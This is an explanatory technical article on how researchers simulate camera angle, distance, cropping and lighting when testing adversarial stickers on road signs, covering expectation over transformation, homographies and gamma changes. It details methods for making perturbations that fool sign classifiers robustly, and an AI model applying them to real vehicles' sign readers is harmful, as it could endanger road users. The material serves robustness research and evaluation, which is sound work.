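# Simulating viewing angle, lighting and focus when testing adversarial attacks on road signs

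## Why viewing conditions are simulated

The last stage of a system that reads road signs from a car's camera is an image classifier, nowadays a neural network, which assigns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 30", to a small picture of a sign. Researchers have known since 2013 that a calculated change to the picture, often a very slight one, can make such a network output the wrong label. On a real sign, the change has to be made in ink or paint, and a moving car's camera records the sign from a different place in every frame. A pattern that fools the classifier from one spot may fail to fool it a few metres further on. Researchers therefore test how dependable a pattern is under many views, and they run most of these tests in software. A program takes one image of the sign and computes hundreds of others, each approximating what a camera might record from another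 angle or distance, in different light, or slightly out of focus.

The most obvious reason to simulate viewing conditions is the expense of physical tests. In *DARTS*, a study of adversarial road signs, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) judged it "prohibitively expensive" to print and test every candidate in the real world. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) attacked all 1,806 ordered pairs of sign classes under 100 simulated views each, about 180,000 images, while their main field test with printed stickers covered two of those pairs in 420 photographs. A program can also apply exactly the same 100 views to the altered and unaltered signs, which nobody can do on a street.

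An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it, and the alteration is called the perturbation. If *x* is the image of the sign as a list of pixel values and δ is the perturbation, the adversarial example is *x′* = *x* + δ. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) includes the usual condition that people cannot see the change. That condition fits road signs badly, because a camera has to detect the change from across a street. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put clearly visible black and white stickers on a stop sign, shaped to pass for graffiti.

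A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the specific wrong label the attacker chose, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Road-sign studies mostly report targeted success, which is harder to achieve, so their figures understate how often the classifier mislabels signs.

The usual test dataset is GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains 51,839 colour images of signs in 43 classes. Images are usually resized to 32×32 pixels for the classifier. The networks in the three road-sign studies above correctly label between 95% and 99% of the test images. Eykholt's and Feng's teams, who had American stop signs available, replaced the German stop signs in the data with American ones.

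### From the plate to 32×32 pixels

The perturbation changes before a camera captures it. Printers do not reproduce the computed colours exactly, and dirt may cover part of the sign. Sun, shade and weather also alter the brightness and colour of the light the sign reflects.

The camera's position determines the sign's shape and size in the image. An octagonal sign looks narrower from the side than it does head-on, and its far edge looks shorter than its near edge. If the lens is out of focus, each point on the sign spreads into a small patch, which blurs fine detail. The sensor has a limited number of pixels and adds noise, so it may not record a colour difference that was clear in the computer file.

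Next a detector, a separate program, has to find the sign in the frame. Sitawarin and colleagues used a classical method that extracts edges and searches them for circles; Feng and colleagues used YOLOv3, a neural network that outputs a box around each object. The software cuts out the detected region, and the cut is rarely perfect. How much this matters shows in a test by Eykholt and colleagues, who at first cropped every photograph by hand to match the images they had used in designing their stickers. When they switched to partly random crops that still held most of the sign, average targeted success fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other. (Untargeted success under the random crops was 90% and 100%, so the classifiers had not recovered. They had drifted to other wrong labels.)

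The last step is resizing. A stop sign 30 inches across that fills a 32×32 image gets a little more than one pixel per inch. If the sign was 200 pixels wide in the frame, each pixel of the small image represents about 39 original pixels, while a sign only 16 pixels wide has to be enlarged, with the software interpolating most of the pixels. *DARTS* and *GRAPHITE* compute the perturbation at 32×32 and enlarge it to match the full-size image of the sign. The car's software later shrinks it again, on a pixel grid that may not line up with the first. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that this resampling can weaken the perturbation's effect by blurring the pattern or adding artefacts.

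### Why early examples failed

The first methods for making adversarial examples did not account for any of this chain. They searched for a perturbation that worked on one exact array of pixels. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) shows how easily such a perturbation can fail. It perturbed a picture of a cat so that Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time, labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top label again. That enlargement stretches an image 300 pixels wide by about half a pixel.

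A slight transformation can undo an adversarial perturbation because the perturbation consists of thousands of small changes whose effects add up only while each stays on its own pixel. Rescaling computes every new pixel as a mixture of old neighbours, which cancels much of the fine pattern but leaves an object such as a cat recognisable. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) had already hypothesised in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* that networks tolerate shifts and rescalings of objects, but that this tolerance does not extend to perturbations because they look nothing like objects. They also proposed cropping and rescaling as a remedy.

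Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. One set of patterns, made against a sign classifier with a crude one-step method, cut recognition to 70% of the rate for clean prints at the nearer distance and to 23% at the farther one. The attack was stronger at the farther distance, probably because its coarse pattern stayed visible. Subtler patterns from a slower method did not cut recognition at either distance. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the test used only 30 signs per method and only 30% of the clean prints were recognised from 1.5 metres. But like the zoomed cat, the results are consistent with a single-view pattern working best at one distance and less well at others. A car passes through that distance in a few frames,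 and software that takes a vote over many frames would discard the misreadings from those few.

Lu's team left open whether anyone could build an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. Within about a week, OpenAI reported that it was possible, at least in simulation, by randomly rescaling the image throughout the search for the perturbation.

### Expectation over transformation

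Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned that answer into a general method, expectation over transformation, or EOT. The ordinary problem for one image reads

$$\max_{x'}\ \log P(y^*\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_p<\varepsilon,\quad x'\in[0,1]^d .$$

Here *P*(*y\** | *x′*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label *y\**, ε limits the size of the perturbation, and the last condition keeps all *d* pixel values valid. EOT puts a transformation *t* between the image and the classifier, a function that turns the image of the sign into the image a camera might record under other conditions. The researcher chooses a transformation distribution *T*, meaning a set of such functions with a probability of drawing each, and maximises the average:

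$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon,\quad x'\in[0,1]^d .$$

The limit on size has changed too. The distance *d* is now measured between the altered and unaltered images *after* the transformation, because the classifier receives them in that form.

Because the search averages the logarithm of the target's probability, one bad failure can outweigh many successes, which pushes the search towards patterns that work in every view. Suppose an adversarial example gives the target a probability of 0.99 in nine views out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth. Its average log-probability is about −0.70, slightly worse than the −0.69 of an example that gives 0.5 in every view.

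Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, since *T* usually contains infinitely many transformations. The method draws *n* of them at random and takes the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y^*\mid t_i(x')) .$$

Expectation over Transformation samples new viewing conditions at each step of the search, so the perturbation cannot overfit to one batch of views. Each new pose of a three-dimensional object takes time to render, so Athalye and colleagues reused some poses between steps, replacing at least eight in each batch of 40.

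The search follows the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the objective rises as that pixel's value rises. An attacker with full access to the network (the "white-box" case) can compute the gradient for the pixels of the *transformed* image. But the perturbation is applied to the original image, and the chain rule can convert one gradient into the other only if the transformation *t* has a derivative. Many useful transformations meet this requirement easily. Rotation and rescaling make each new pixel a weighted sum of old ones, *t*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*, whose derivative is the matrix *A*. Clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 lacks a derivative only at the two ends. Rounding every value to one of 256 levels would stop the search because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The transformation needs a derivative only with respect to the pixel values, not the angle or the amount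 of blur, which are drawn at random.

Feng and colleagues worked in the "hard-label" setting, where the attacker sees only the classifier's top label. A tiny change to the perturbation nearly always leaves a single image's label unchanged, so that label is almost useless as a guide. But the share of 100 transformed images that get the target label moves up or down in small steps. Their program estimates a slope by comparing that share before and after random changes to the perturbation. This requires no differentiation, so the transformations can be any code that runs. The attack needs an average of 126,000 queries to the model for each pair of signs.

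### What Athalye and colleagues found

Athalye and colleagues ran their experiments in 2017 and 2018 on Inception v3, which labelled 78.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly. For the two-dimensional test, they took 1,000 images, picked a random target label for each, and scored every result over 1,000 new transformations that combined rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. They then took ten digital 3D models, including a turtle, a sofa and a taxi, and computed surface patterns for 20 random target labels for each one. Finally, they printed two objects in colour and photographed each 100 times.

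| Test | Views per example | Given the target label | Unaltered version labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% (mean) | 70.0% |
| 200 3D objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% (mean) | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 100% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 100% |

In simulation, the classifier misclassified about three in ten of the unaltered images (last column), so some attacks succeeded in views where it would have failed anyway. It almost never chose the target label by chance (0.01% of the time), so the targeted success rates remain valid. The 3D results varied widely around their mean, with most objects scoring high and a few scoring very low.

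The turtle's 82% and the simulated 83.4% are not directly comparable, so their closeness doesn't show that nothing was lost in printing. The simulated figure averages 200 pairings of object and target, while the photographs show two objects, one of which did far worse. The researchers also designed the printed pair for a wider distribution, with camera noise, stronger changes of light and errors in the printer's colours. They chose the camera positions by walking around the objects, which they acknowledge is not random sampling.

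Capturing the true range of physical views would require a perfect model of every physical phenomenon, so Expectation over Transformation (EOT) optimises over a chosen set of simulated views as an approximation. EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work for views outside that set, and success on real photographs has to be checked afterwards. Widening the set also requires a larger perturbation. For example, a perturbation that must work under rotation, shifts and rescaling together has to be larger than one that must withstand only rotation. No example can work under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

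### From EOT to GRAPHITE

Eykholt's team, working on their stop-sign stickers at the same time, thought purely synthetic views might miss physical effects. Their method, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), presented at a 2018 conference, averaged over real photographs of signs from various distances and angles, supplemented by random crops, brightness changes and spatial distortions. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking and preparing so many photographs for each example takes a lot of work, and most later road-sign work agreed. Sitawarin and colleagues started from a single image and generated all the variation in software by changing the perspective, adding a constant to every pixel to change brightness, and resizing. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng and colleagues then sorted the effects into three classes from classical computer vision. Geometric transformations change the shape and position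 of the sign in the image. For a flat sign, a single 3×3 matrix, called a homography, covers rotation, shift and zoom, and a random crop follows it. Radiometric transformations change the sign's appearance under different light, which they modelled by raising each pixel value to a power (a gamma change). Filtering transformations model focus with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. *GRAPHITE* combines one transformation from each class in every simulated view, but leaves out sensor noise, which Athalye's team had included.

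## Viewing angle, distance and cropping as a homography

Geometry is the part of a viewing condition that software can simulate most exactly, because a road sign is nearly flat. To simulate a side view of a turtle, a program needs the turtle's whole shape. For a flat surface, a single 3×3 matrix maps every point in one view to its position in another, whatever the picture on the surface, provided the camera's lens does not bend straight lines.

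*Robust Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the GRAPHITE paper, writes this matrix as the product *H* = *APR*. *R* rotates the sign and moves it away from the camera, *P* projects it onto the camera's image plane, and *A* converts positions on that plane into pixels. The paper does not give the entries, but simple trigonometry gives them for a sign that turns about a vertical axis.

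### Deriving the matrix

The origin is at the centre of the sign, with *X* measured to the right and *Y* measured downwards, as in image rows. A pinhole camera at distance *D* points at the centre. When the sign turns by an angle θ about its vertical axis, the point (*X*, *Y*) keeps its height and its sideways position shrinks to *X* cos θ. Its distance from the camera, measured along the camera's line of sight, becomes *D* + *X* sin θ, because one half of the sign swings away from the camera and the other half towards it.

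The projection follows from similar triangles. If the image plane lies at a distance *f* behind the pinhole (the focal length), every sideways or vertical position shrinks by the factor *f* divided by the point's depth:

$$x'=\frac{fX\cos\theta}{D+X\sin\theta},\qquad y'=\frac{fY}{D+X\sin\theta}.$$

The cosine narrows the whole sign. The denominator changes from one side of the sign to the other, so the far edge is shorter than the near one.

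Multiplying a matrix by (*X*, *Y*) can only add up multiples of *X* and *Y*, and these formulas divide by *X* as well. Homogeneous coordinates get round the difficulty. They add a third number to each point and let the triple (*a*, *b*, *w*) stand for the point (*a*/*w*, *b*/*w*), so that the division waits until the end:

$$\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\w\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}f\cos\theta&0&0\\0&f&0\\\sin\theta&0&D\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x'=\frac aw,\quad y'=\frac bw .$$

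This is *PR* for a flat sign. The last factor, with *s* pixels per unit of length and the image centre at pixel (*c*<sub>x</sub>, *c*<sub>y</sub>), is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}s&0&c_x\\0&s&c_y\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying all nine entries of a 3×3 matrix by the same nonzero number scales *a*, *b* and *w* equally and leaves *x′* and *y′* unchanged, so the matrix has only eight free parameters. Sitawarin and colleagues fix the scale by setting the last entry to 1. In the matrix for *PR*, this means dividing every entry by *D*, which makes the bottom row (sin θ/*D*, 0, 1). The first entry in that row produces all the perspective. When the sign is nearly head-on or far away, this entry is close to zero and parallel edges stay almost parallel.

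*H* maps the sign to an image, but a simulation starts from a photograph of the sign, which has its own matrix, *H*₀. The product *HH*₀⁻¹ undoes the photograph's view and applies the new one, so two images of the same flat surface are also related by a homography. If the photograph was taken head-on, *H*₀ only scales and shifts.

### Filling in the pixels

A program could push each pixel of the old image to its new position, but the new positions rarely land on the pixel grid, and some pixels of the new image would receive nothing. Image software therefore works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it applies the inverse matrix and looks up the place in the old image that the pixel came from. In the coordinates used above,

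$$X=\frac{D\,x'}{f\cos\theta-x'\sin\theta},\qquad Y=\frac{D\,y'\cos\theta}{f\cos\theta-x'\sin\theta}.$$

The inverse exists for every angle short of 90°, at which the camera sees the sign edge-on.

The place it finds usually lies between four old pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them. If the place is a fraction *p* of a pixel to the right of the upper-left neighbour and a fraction *q* below it, the new value is

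$$(1-p)(1-q)\,v_{00}+p(1-q)\,v_{10}+(1-p)q\,v_{01}+pq\,v_{11},$$

where *v*₀₀ is the value of the upper-left neighbour, *v*₁₀ that of the upper-right one, and so on. The weights depend on the angle and distance and not on the colours, so expectation over transformation can carry gradients through a change of perspective as easily as through a rotation.

Some pixels in the warped image map to points outside the original, and the program has to fill them. The homography function in deepinv, an open-source imaging library, uses bilinear interpolation by default and extends the image past its border by reflection. A road-sign study that did this would have mirrored scenery, or mirrored parts of the sign, in the corners of its simulated views. Other programs fill these pixels with black.

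### A 30-inch sign at 50 degrees

Feng and colleagues draw θ uniformly between −50° and 50° and put their stickers on a stop sign 30 inches across. The effect of distance is easiest to see at the end of that range. The figures below follow only from the two projection formulas and are not results from *GRAPHITE*.

At 50°, one side edge of the sign is 15 × sin 50° ≈ 11.5 inches nearer to the camera than the centre, and the other is 11.5 inches farther away. From 3 feet (36 inches), the near edge is 24.5 inches away and the far edge 47.5 inches, so the near edge looks 47.5/24.5 ≈ 1.9 times as tall as the far edge. From 40 feet (480 inches), it looks only 491.5/468.5 ≈ 1.05 times as tall.

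| Distance to centre | Width, compared with head-on | Near edge compared with far edge | Share of the width taken by the near half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ft | 72% | 1.94 times as tall | 66% |
| 5 ft | 67% | 1.47 | 60% |
| 10 ft | 65% | 1.21 | 55% |
| 20 ft | 64% | 1.10 | 52% |
| 40 ft | 64% | 1.05 | 51% |

The width settles at cos 50°, or 64%, as the distance grows. It is larger close up because the near half gains more from being close than the far half loses from being distant. In general the ratio is

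$$\frac{\cos\theta}{1-(X_0\sin\theta/D)^2},$$

where *X*₀ is half the sign's width. The last column matters most for a perturbation, since a sticker in the middle of the sign no longer appears in the middle of the image. From 3 feet, the point halfway between the two edges of the *image* is a point on the sign 4.8 inches to the near side of its centre.

θ itself needs some care. It is the angle between the sign and the camera's sensor, and it equals the angle from which the camera sees the sign only because the derivation points the camera at the sign. A camera that looks straight ahead from a car does not do that. If the sign stands a distance *T* to one side, the horizontal formula becomes

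$$x'=\frac{f(X\cos\theta+T)}{D+X\sin\theta},$$

and for a sign that faces straight back down the road θ is zero. Then every point of the sign has the same depth, and the image is an exact scaled copy of the sign however far to the side it stands. A person who gets out at the same spot and points a phone at the sign will record a narrower one. So an angle marked out on the ground does not settle what shape a car's camera records, and a test with a hand-aimed camera probably exaggerates the foreshortening a forward-facing one would see (lens distortion complicates this, as the last part of this section explains).

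### The crop

After changing the perspective, Feng and colleagues simulate an imperfect detector. They find the tightest square that contains the whole transformed sign, make it up to 3.125% larger or smaller, and shift it sideways and vertically by up to 3.125%. They draw all these errors uniformly, then resize the crop to the original resolution, which is 244×244 pixels in their GTSRB experiments.

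The percentage is 1/32, so each error is at most one pixel of the classifier's 32×32 input, or a little under an inch on a 30-inch sign. The errors can add up. With the smallest square, the largest shift, and equal shrinkage on both sides, the crop cuts a pixel and a half off one edge of the sign and leaves half a pixel of background at the opposite edge.

Even a shift of a pixel or less matters, because the perturbation is a grid of 32×32 cells, the same resolution as the input. If the crop is off by half a cell, every pixel that the classifier receives is an equal mixture of two neighbouring cells, so a pattern that alternates between lighter and darker from cell to cell cancels out, while broad patches remain. The random crop therefore favours patches several cells wide. Feng and colleagues say that working at low resolution can encourage "blockier perturbations" that a camera can pick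 up.

It is harder to judge whether one pixel is enough, because the paper describes the crop as an allowance for cropping errors but reports no measurement of how far off a detector's boxes actually are. Eykholt's team saw success drop with partly random crops, so the allowance is worth getting right. When Feng and colleagues filmed their signs from an approaching car, the detector failed to find the sign in some frames, mostly the earliest and most distant ones, and they cropped those by hand.

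The simulated and real crops may also differ in shape. In simulation the crop is square, so a sign at 50° appears narrow, with background on both sides. For the real photographs, the paper describes cutting out the detector's box, which would be narrow around a narrow sign, and resizing it to 32×32. Unless the box was first widened to a square, which the paper does not mention, the resizing would have stretched the sign back to full width. For a distant sign, this would undo nearly all of the effect of the viewing angle, and the classifier would receive something close to a head-on view. The simulated views would then be harder than the photographs in this respect.

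### What a focal length of 3 feet could mean

Cropping and resizing also remove much of the effect of distance. Seen head-on, a sign at 3 feet and a sign at 40 feet look the same, apart from lost detail, once a program crops each one and scales it to 32 pixels. The effect of focal length disappears entirely. Focal length multiplies *x′* and *y′* alike, so a longer lens only enlarges the sign, and resizing the crop reverses the enlargement.

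That makes one of *GRAPHITE*'s settings puzzling. Its parameter table lists a "base focal length (*f*)" of 3 feet but no range of distances, though the appendix describes simulating rotation and "different viewing distances". A real focal length of 3 feet, about 914 millimetres, would suit a telescope rather than a car's camera, and it would make no difference to the picture after a tight crop.

The number makes sense as a distance. A common way to turn a photograph in software is to treat it as a life-sized card at distance *f* from the pinhole. With *D* = *f* and θ = 0, the projection formulas reduce to *x′* = *X* and *y′* = *Y*, so an unturned card comes out unchanged. If the program does this, the virtual camera stands 3 feet from the sign, and "base" may mean that the program then varies the distance. This is an inference, because the appendix does not define how *f* enters *H*, and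 the README for Feng and colleagues' published code does not list *f* among the settings it suggests tuning. The routine that builds the matrices would show how the program uses *f*.

Suppose the simulation uses a distance of 3 feet throughout. A 30-inch stop sign at 50° then fills about 20 of the 32 columns in the cropped image, with 13 columns for the near half and 7 for the far half. From 40 feet at the same angle, the sign also fills about 20 columns, but each half gets about 10. Its centre line is therefore about three columns from where the simulation puts it, which is three times the largest shift that the random crop allows. The simulated set would contain steep views with strong perspective and shallow views with weak perspective, but it would lack the steep, nearly symmetrical views that a distant sign produces.

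The field tests in *GRAPHITE* could not have exposed such a gap. Feng and colleagues photographed the sign from 14 positions taken from Eykholt's team. They used angles of up to 45° at 5 feet, 30° at 10 feet, and 15° at 15 and 20 feet, but only head-on views at 25, 30 and 40 feet, so they tested steep angles only at short distances. In the most lopsided view, from 5 feet at 45°, the sign's near edge appears about 1.4 times as tall as its far edge, which is well within the range that simulating a camera at 3 feet would cover.

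The pattern was less effective from 5 feet at 45°, although the success rate alone doesn't show this. In the first round of photographs, ten for each position, the classifier gave all ten from that position the target label, "speed limit 30", but its average confidence was 0.45, compared with 0.95 at 30° from the same distance.

### Rotations, affine maps and moving corners

Papers on adversarial examples use "rotation" for two different things. Turning a picture in its own plane, as one turns a photograph on a table, takes a single angle φ:

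$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi&0\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In-plane rotation preserves lengths and angles. It simulates a tilted camera or a crooked sign but not a view from the side, so a figure such as "±50°" means little without its axis. Athalye's team rotated their flat photographs in the plane, whereas *GRAPHITE* rotates the sign about a vertical axis and lists no in-plane rotation among its parameters. It also lists no tilt about a horizontal axis, which would simulate looking up at a sign on a tall post.

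An affine map allows more kinds of change. Its bottom row is (0, 0, 1), which leaves six free numbers, enough for shifts, rotations in the plane, stretches and shears (a shear slides the top of a picture sideways relative to the bottom). Parallel lines remain parallel, so affine maps imitate distant signs well and close ones poorly. At 40 feet, an affine map would miss only about the 5% difference between the two edges of the sign in the worked example. At 3 feet, it cannot produce the sign's lopsided shape. The classifier in *GRAPHITE* was trained on signs with random rotation, translation and shear, which are all affine, so it had less training on lopsided signs than on slanted ones.

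Sitawarin and colleagues use all eight degrees of freedom without modelling a camera. Their program moves each of the image's four corners to a new point and finds the matrix that produces those moves. Each corner gives one equation for its horizontal position and one for its vertical position, so the four corners give enough equations to solve for the eight unknowns. General image software offers both approaches. OpenMV's *Perspective correction*, a guide to programming small cameras, describes a ready-made function that covers one family of warps with a few parameters and a hand-built matrix that can map any quadrilateral to any other.

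The corner method reaches views that *GRAPHITE*'s rotation leaves out, such as a sign seen from below or slightly askew, but its settings have no direct physical meaning. Six numbers fix the position of a rigid sign in front of a given camera, three for rotation and three for location. The corner method has eight free numbers, so most random corner movements give a shape that this camera could not record. For example, a sign far enough away to look tiny cannot have a near edge that appears twice as tall as its far edge. Cropping hides some of these contradictions because it discards the sign's size in the image. Even then, a permitted corner movement does not show which angles and distances an attack was tested at.

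A reimplementation of GRAPHITE's white-box attack made it clearer how much the choice of geometric model matters. Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version for *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a 2023 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, partly because the GRAPHITE paper omitted several settings that had to be found in the code. They measured an average transform-robustness of 75.4% with GRAPHITE's own transformations, near the published 77.5%, and 55.0% with a different set of 100 transformations. They suspect that the attack somewhat overfits the set it comes with.

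In a further experiment they applied various changes to the image, first singly and then in combination. Transform-robustness fell from an average of 0.70 to 0.23 with a change of perspective alone, and to 0.35 with the most harmful change of brightness. This suggests that geometry is the harder test, but only at the strengths they chose. The paper gives the strength of the perspective change as "0.5", without an angle or a distance, and it may well be far outside the range produced by ±50° at 3 feet. In the laboratory, with a real European stop sign and patches on ordinary office paper, they again found the attack fairly tolerant of lighting and very sensitive to angle and distance. A small movement of the camera could make a successful attack fail. They describe these physical tests as qualitative, so there is no success rate to compare.

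A test can also take its views from real photographs rather than invent them. *REAP*, a benchmark for adversarial patches (Hingun, 2023), takes more than 14,000 signs from street photographs and gives each one its own geometric and lighting transformation, which a program uses to place a patch on that sign. The range of views is therefore limited to those in the photographs.

Hull, Wang and Chau built an open-source library that renders entire three-dimensional scenes, such as a mailbox on a city street, and passes gradients back through the rendering to an object's texture. For a perfectly flat sign and an ideal lens, a renderer puts every point exactly where the homography does, but it needs much more computation. The extra computation is worthwhile when the object has depth or the light must come from a particular direction.

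### How distance removes detail

The homography is a rule about positions, and with perfectly sharp images it would lose nothing that its inverse could not restore. The loss comes from pixels. If *F* is the focal length expressed in pixels, a head-on sign of width *W* spans *FW*/*D* pixels. Take a camera with *F* = 1,000, which on a sensor 1,920 pixels wide gives a field of view of about 88°. A 30-inch sign spans 500 pixels at 5 feet, about 62 at 40 feet, 32 at 78 feet and 16 at 160 feet. (A turn of 50° would take away another third of the width.)

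Beyond 78 feet, the sign covers fewer pixels in this camera's image than the classifier's input has, and enlarging the crop adds no detail. At 160 feet, an inch of the sign is half a pixel wide, so the camera blends a pattern of one-inch cells together, and no later step can recover it.

At distances under 78 feet, the software has to shrink the crop, and the result depends on the resizing method. An outline on image warping from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, states that shrinking an image always requires smoothing it first, while enlarging it does not. Without smoothing, detail too fine for the new grid reappears as a false coarse pattern, called aliasing, which is familiar from striped shirts on television. Plain bilinear interpolation from 244 pixels to 32 uses only four of the roughly 58 old pixels behind each new one. A method that averages all 58 can give the classifier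 noticeably different values from the same photograph. Two laboratories with the same sign, camera and network could therefore measure different success rates because their resizing functions differ.

The random resizing in *DARTS* imitates the different pixel counts of near and distant signs. Sitawarin and colleagues use bilinear interpolation for the images and nearest-neighbour interpolation for the mask, the map of zeros and ones that confines the perturbation to the sign. Bilinear interpolation would turn the values at the mask's border into fractions. During the search, their transformations take a 32×32 image and produce another of the same size. Each warp at that size mixes neighbouring pixels, so the simulated views are probably softer than a crop from a good camera at close range.

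*GRAPHITE* warps the image at 244×244 and then shrinks it, which preserves more detail. It has no separate step for low pixel counts. If its program does vary the distance, a sign that fills the frame at 3 feet would have to move back to about 23 feet before it fell below 32 pixels and began to lose detail that the classifier could have used. If the simulated distance never gets that long, the sign is always sharper than the classifier's input requires, and a pattern's failure at long range could go unnoticed.

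The appendix to *GRAPHITE* describes warping, cropping and resizing the image in turn, and the image must then be resized again to fit the classifier's input size. Repeated resampling adds blur that comes from the program rather than a camera. To avoid this, a program can write the crop as a shift matrix and the resizing as a scale matrix, multiply both into the homography, and interpolate only once. The image-augmentation tools from FluxML, a group that maintains machine-learning software for the Julia language, do this automatically and compute only the pixels inside the crop.

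Small images also limit how strong a warp can be. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles, Feng and colleagues cut the rotation from ±50° to ±10° and dropped the lighting changes. They did this so that the classifier would still label unattacked images correctly in more than half of the transformed views.

### Where a flat model fails

Suppose a knock has bent a 30-inch sign so that its middle stands one inch in front of its edges. Seen from far away at 50°, the middle shifts sideways in the image by sin 50° ≈ 0.77 inches, measured at the scale of the sign's height, or about 0.8 of a pixel in a 32-pixel crop. That is within the one-pixel tolerance for shifts, but the random crop moves the whole sign together and the dent moves only part of it, so tolerance to the crop does not guarantee tolerance to the dent. A sign with one sharp fold needs two homographies,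 one for each flat piece. At 0° and long range, the dent has almost no effect on positions.

The same arithmetic resolves most worries about raised stickers. A sticker an eighth of an inch thick shifts by a tenth of a pixel at 50°. A corner that has peeled half an inch away from the sign shifts by 0.4 of a pixel. It also casts a shadow and may hide what is behind it, and a homography can't show either effect. Placement is a more serious problem. A simulated perturbation is part of the sign's image and moves with it perfectly, but a person may put a real sticker on crooked. Hamon and Junklewitz argue for a separate set of transformations applied to the patch alone, before the change of view, and they include a 5° rotation of this kind in their tests.

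A homography cannot reproduce glare, because it moves colours around without changing them. A shiny sign can reflect the sun towards one position on the road and look normal a few feet further on. To simulate this, a program needs the direction of the sun and a description of how the surface reflects light, and it has to link the brightness of each simulated view to the viewing angle. *GRAPHITE* samples lighting and viewing angle separately. Feng and colleagues list sun glare among the effects that their transformations failed to capture.

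Lenticular prints, which Sitawarin and colleagues tested in *DARTS*, are an extreme case of a surface whose appearance depends on viewing angle. These ridged plastic pictures flip from one image to another as the viewer moves. Warping a photograph taken from one side cannot produce the picture seen from the other. Simulating such a print therefore requires a separate photograph for each range of angles, with a homography valid only within that range.

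Lens distortion bends straight lines, whereas a homography keeps them straight. Wide-angle lenses, which suit a camera that has to cover a whole road, pull points towards the centre of the image. A simple model moves a point at distance *r* from the centre to *r*(1 + *kr*²), with *r* in focal lengths. With *k* = −0.3, and a sign halfway to the edge of the picture at *r* = 0.5, the lens compresses the sign more along the line to the centre than across it. A round sign beside the road then comes out about 16% narrower than it is tall, as a distant sign would if turned by 33°. Over a sign 40 feet away, the distortion differs from an affine map by only about a quarter of a pixel in a 32-pixel crop, so a homography can imitate it well if the range of simulated angles is wide enough to include the extra narrowing. At 3 feet, a 30-inch stop sign spans over 40% of the picture's width in the 1,000-pixel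 camera described above. The distortion then varies across the sign and curves its straight edges, which a homography cannot reproduce.

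## Lighting as a gamma change

A program simulates different lighting by changing each pixel's value and leaving it in place, unlike a homography, which only moves a sign's colours around the image. Lighting is harder to calculate from physics than geometry is, because the outline of a flat sign depends only on the camera's position and lens, while its colours depend on the sun, the sky, the ink, the sign's surface and the camera's own processing. Road-sign studies mostly use a few random numbers per view instead of modelling these factors.

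Feng and colleagues use one number, γ. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 (none of a colour) to 1 (the most the file can hold), their program computes

$$x_{\text{out}}=x_{\text{in}}^{\gamma}$$

separately for the red, green and blue values of every pixel. An exponent above 1 darkens the image and an exponent below 1 brightens it. The limits in *GRAPHITE* are 3.5 for darkening and 1/3.5, about 0.29, for brightening, and each of these two changes exactly undoes the other.

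| Original value | After γ = 3.5 | After γ = 1/3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 3.5, greys of 0.1 and 0.2 both end up within one level of black in an ordinary 256-level image file, so a pattern made of dark shades disappears. Light shades move further apart, with 0.8 and 0.9 becoming 0.46 and 0.69. Brightening has the opposite effect and sharply separates shades near black. At γ = 1/3.5, level 0 stays at 0 while level 1 jumps to level 52, which turns faint camera noise in a dark area into visible speckle.

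A gamma change leaves channel values of 0 and 1 unchanged, because 0 and 1 raised to any positive power are still 0 and 1. It therefore has no effect on the eight colours whose three channels contain only zeros and ones (black, white, and the purest red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). Feng and colleagues mention this limitation in an appendix, after it had spoiled one of their attacks.

Most other colours change in saturation as well as brightness. A stop-sign red of (0.7, 0.1, 0.15) becomes (0.29, 0.0003, 0.001) at γ = 3.5, which is a darker, more saturated red. At γ = 1/3.5 it becomes (0.90, 0.52, 0.58), which is pink.

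### Drawing γ at random

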